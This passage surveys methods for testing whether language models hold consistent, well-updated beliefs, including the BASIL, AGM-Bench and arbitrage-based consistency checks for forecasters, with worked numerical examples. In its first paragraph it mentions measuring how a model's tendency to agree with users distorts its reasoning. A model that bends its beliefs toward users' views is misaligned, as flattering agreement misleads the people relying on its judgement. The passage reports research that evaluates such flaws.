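The same check works on stated beliefs. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, and compares the posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives, to measure how the model's tendency to agree with users affects its reasoning.

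Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's cards from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. The changes in these beliefs were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). The model also gave weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Imran and colleagues found changes that were too small but roughly in the right direction, so a designer cannot correct for a single, known bias. The contrast does not prove that stated beliefs are worse than token probabilities, because poker is a harder task.

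*AGM-Bench* tests beliefs without degrees. It draws on the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Under this theory, an agent given a statement that conflicts with its beliefs should adopt the statement, stay consistent, and change no more than necessary. The benchmark has 2,400 artificial scenarios and covers seven models.

All seven models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they changed more than necessary, giving up beliefs that the information did not affect. After several revisions in a row, they kept some statements they should have withdrawn and withdrew others they should have kept. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series of revisions.

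The edited model in the Wikidata experiment had the opposite problem, since it did not change an occupation that should have changed. A designer therefore needs two sets of test questions for any imposed belief, one about propositions whose probabilities should change and another about propositions whose probabilities should stay the same.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned the sure-loss argument into a measurement in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They ask a model logically related questions one at a time and calculate how much profit a bettor could guarantee from its answers. The bettor trades in a simulated market whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

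Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The bettor moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count any guaranteed gain of 0.01 or more as a failure. If the flood program gave heavy rain a probability of 0.5 but kept the old 0.7 for no heavy rain, the bettor would gain about 0.043.

The measure is stricter about the same gap near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability means a large change in odds. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a guaranteed gain of about 0.057.

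Besides negation, the ten checks include implication, conditional probabilities and whether two wordings of a question get the same answer. Paleka and colleagues ran most models on 5,000 sets of questions from prediction markets and news articles. On the market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check 58% of the time, the rewording check 56%, the conditional probability check 41% and the implication check 27%. The models tested are old, but the method doesn't require knowing the true outcomes and works equally well on new models.

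Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so some checks are poor guides to accuracy. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation.

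The bettor's final prices are consistent, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them as improved forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related ones, gets the model's answers and returns the corrected price. Its forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it and 0.7 to a rewording of that. Correcting the first pair gives about 0.55 for the original question, and correcting the second pair gives about 0.65 for the first rewording, so the two still disagree.

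Repeating the procedure made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the checks used for the corrections. It did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues also note that a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording tests perfectly.
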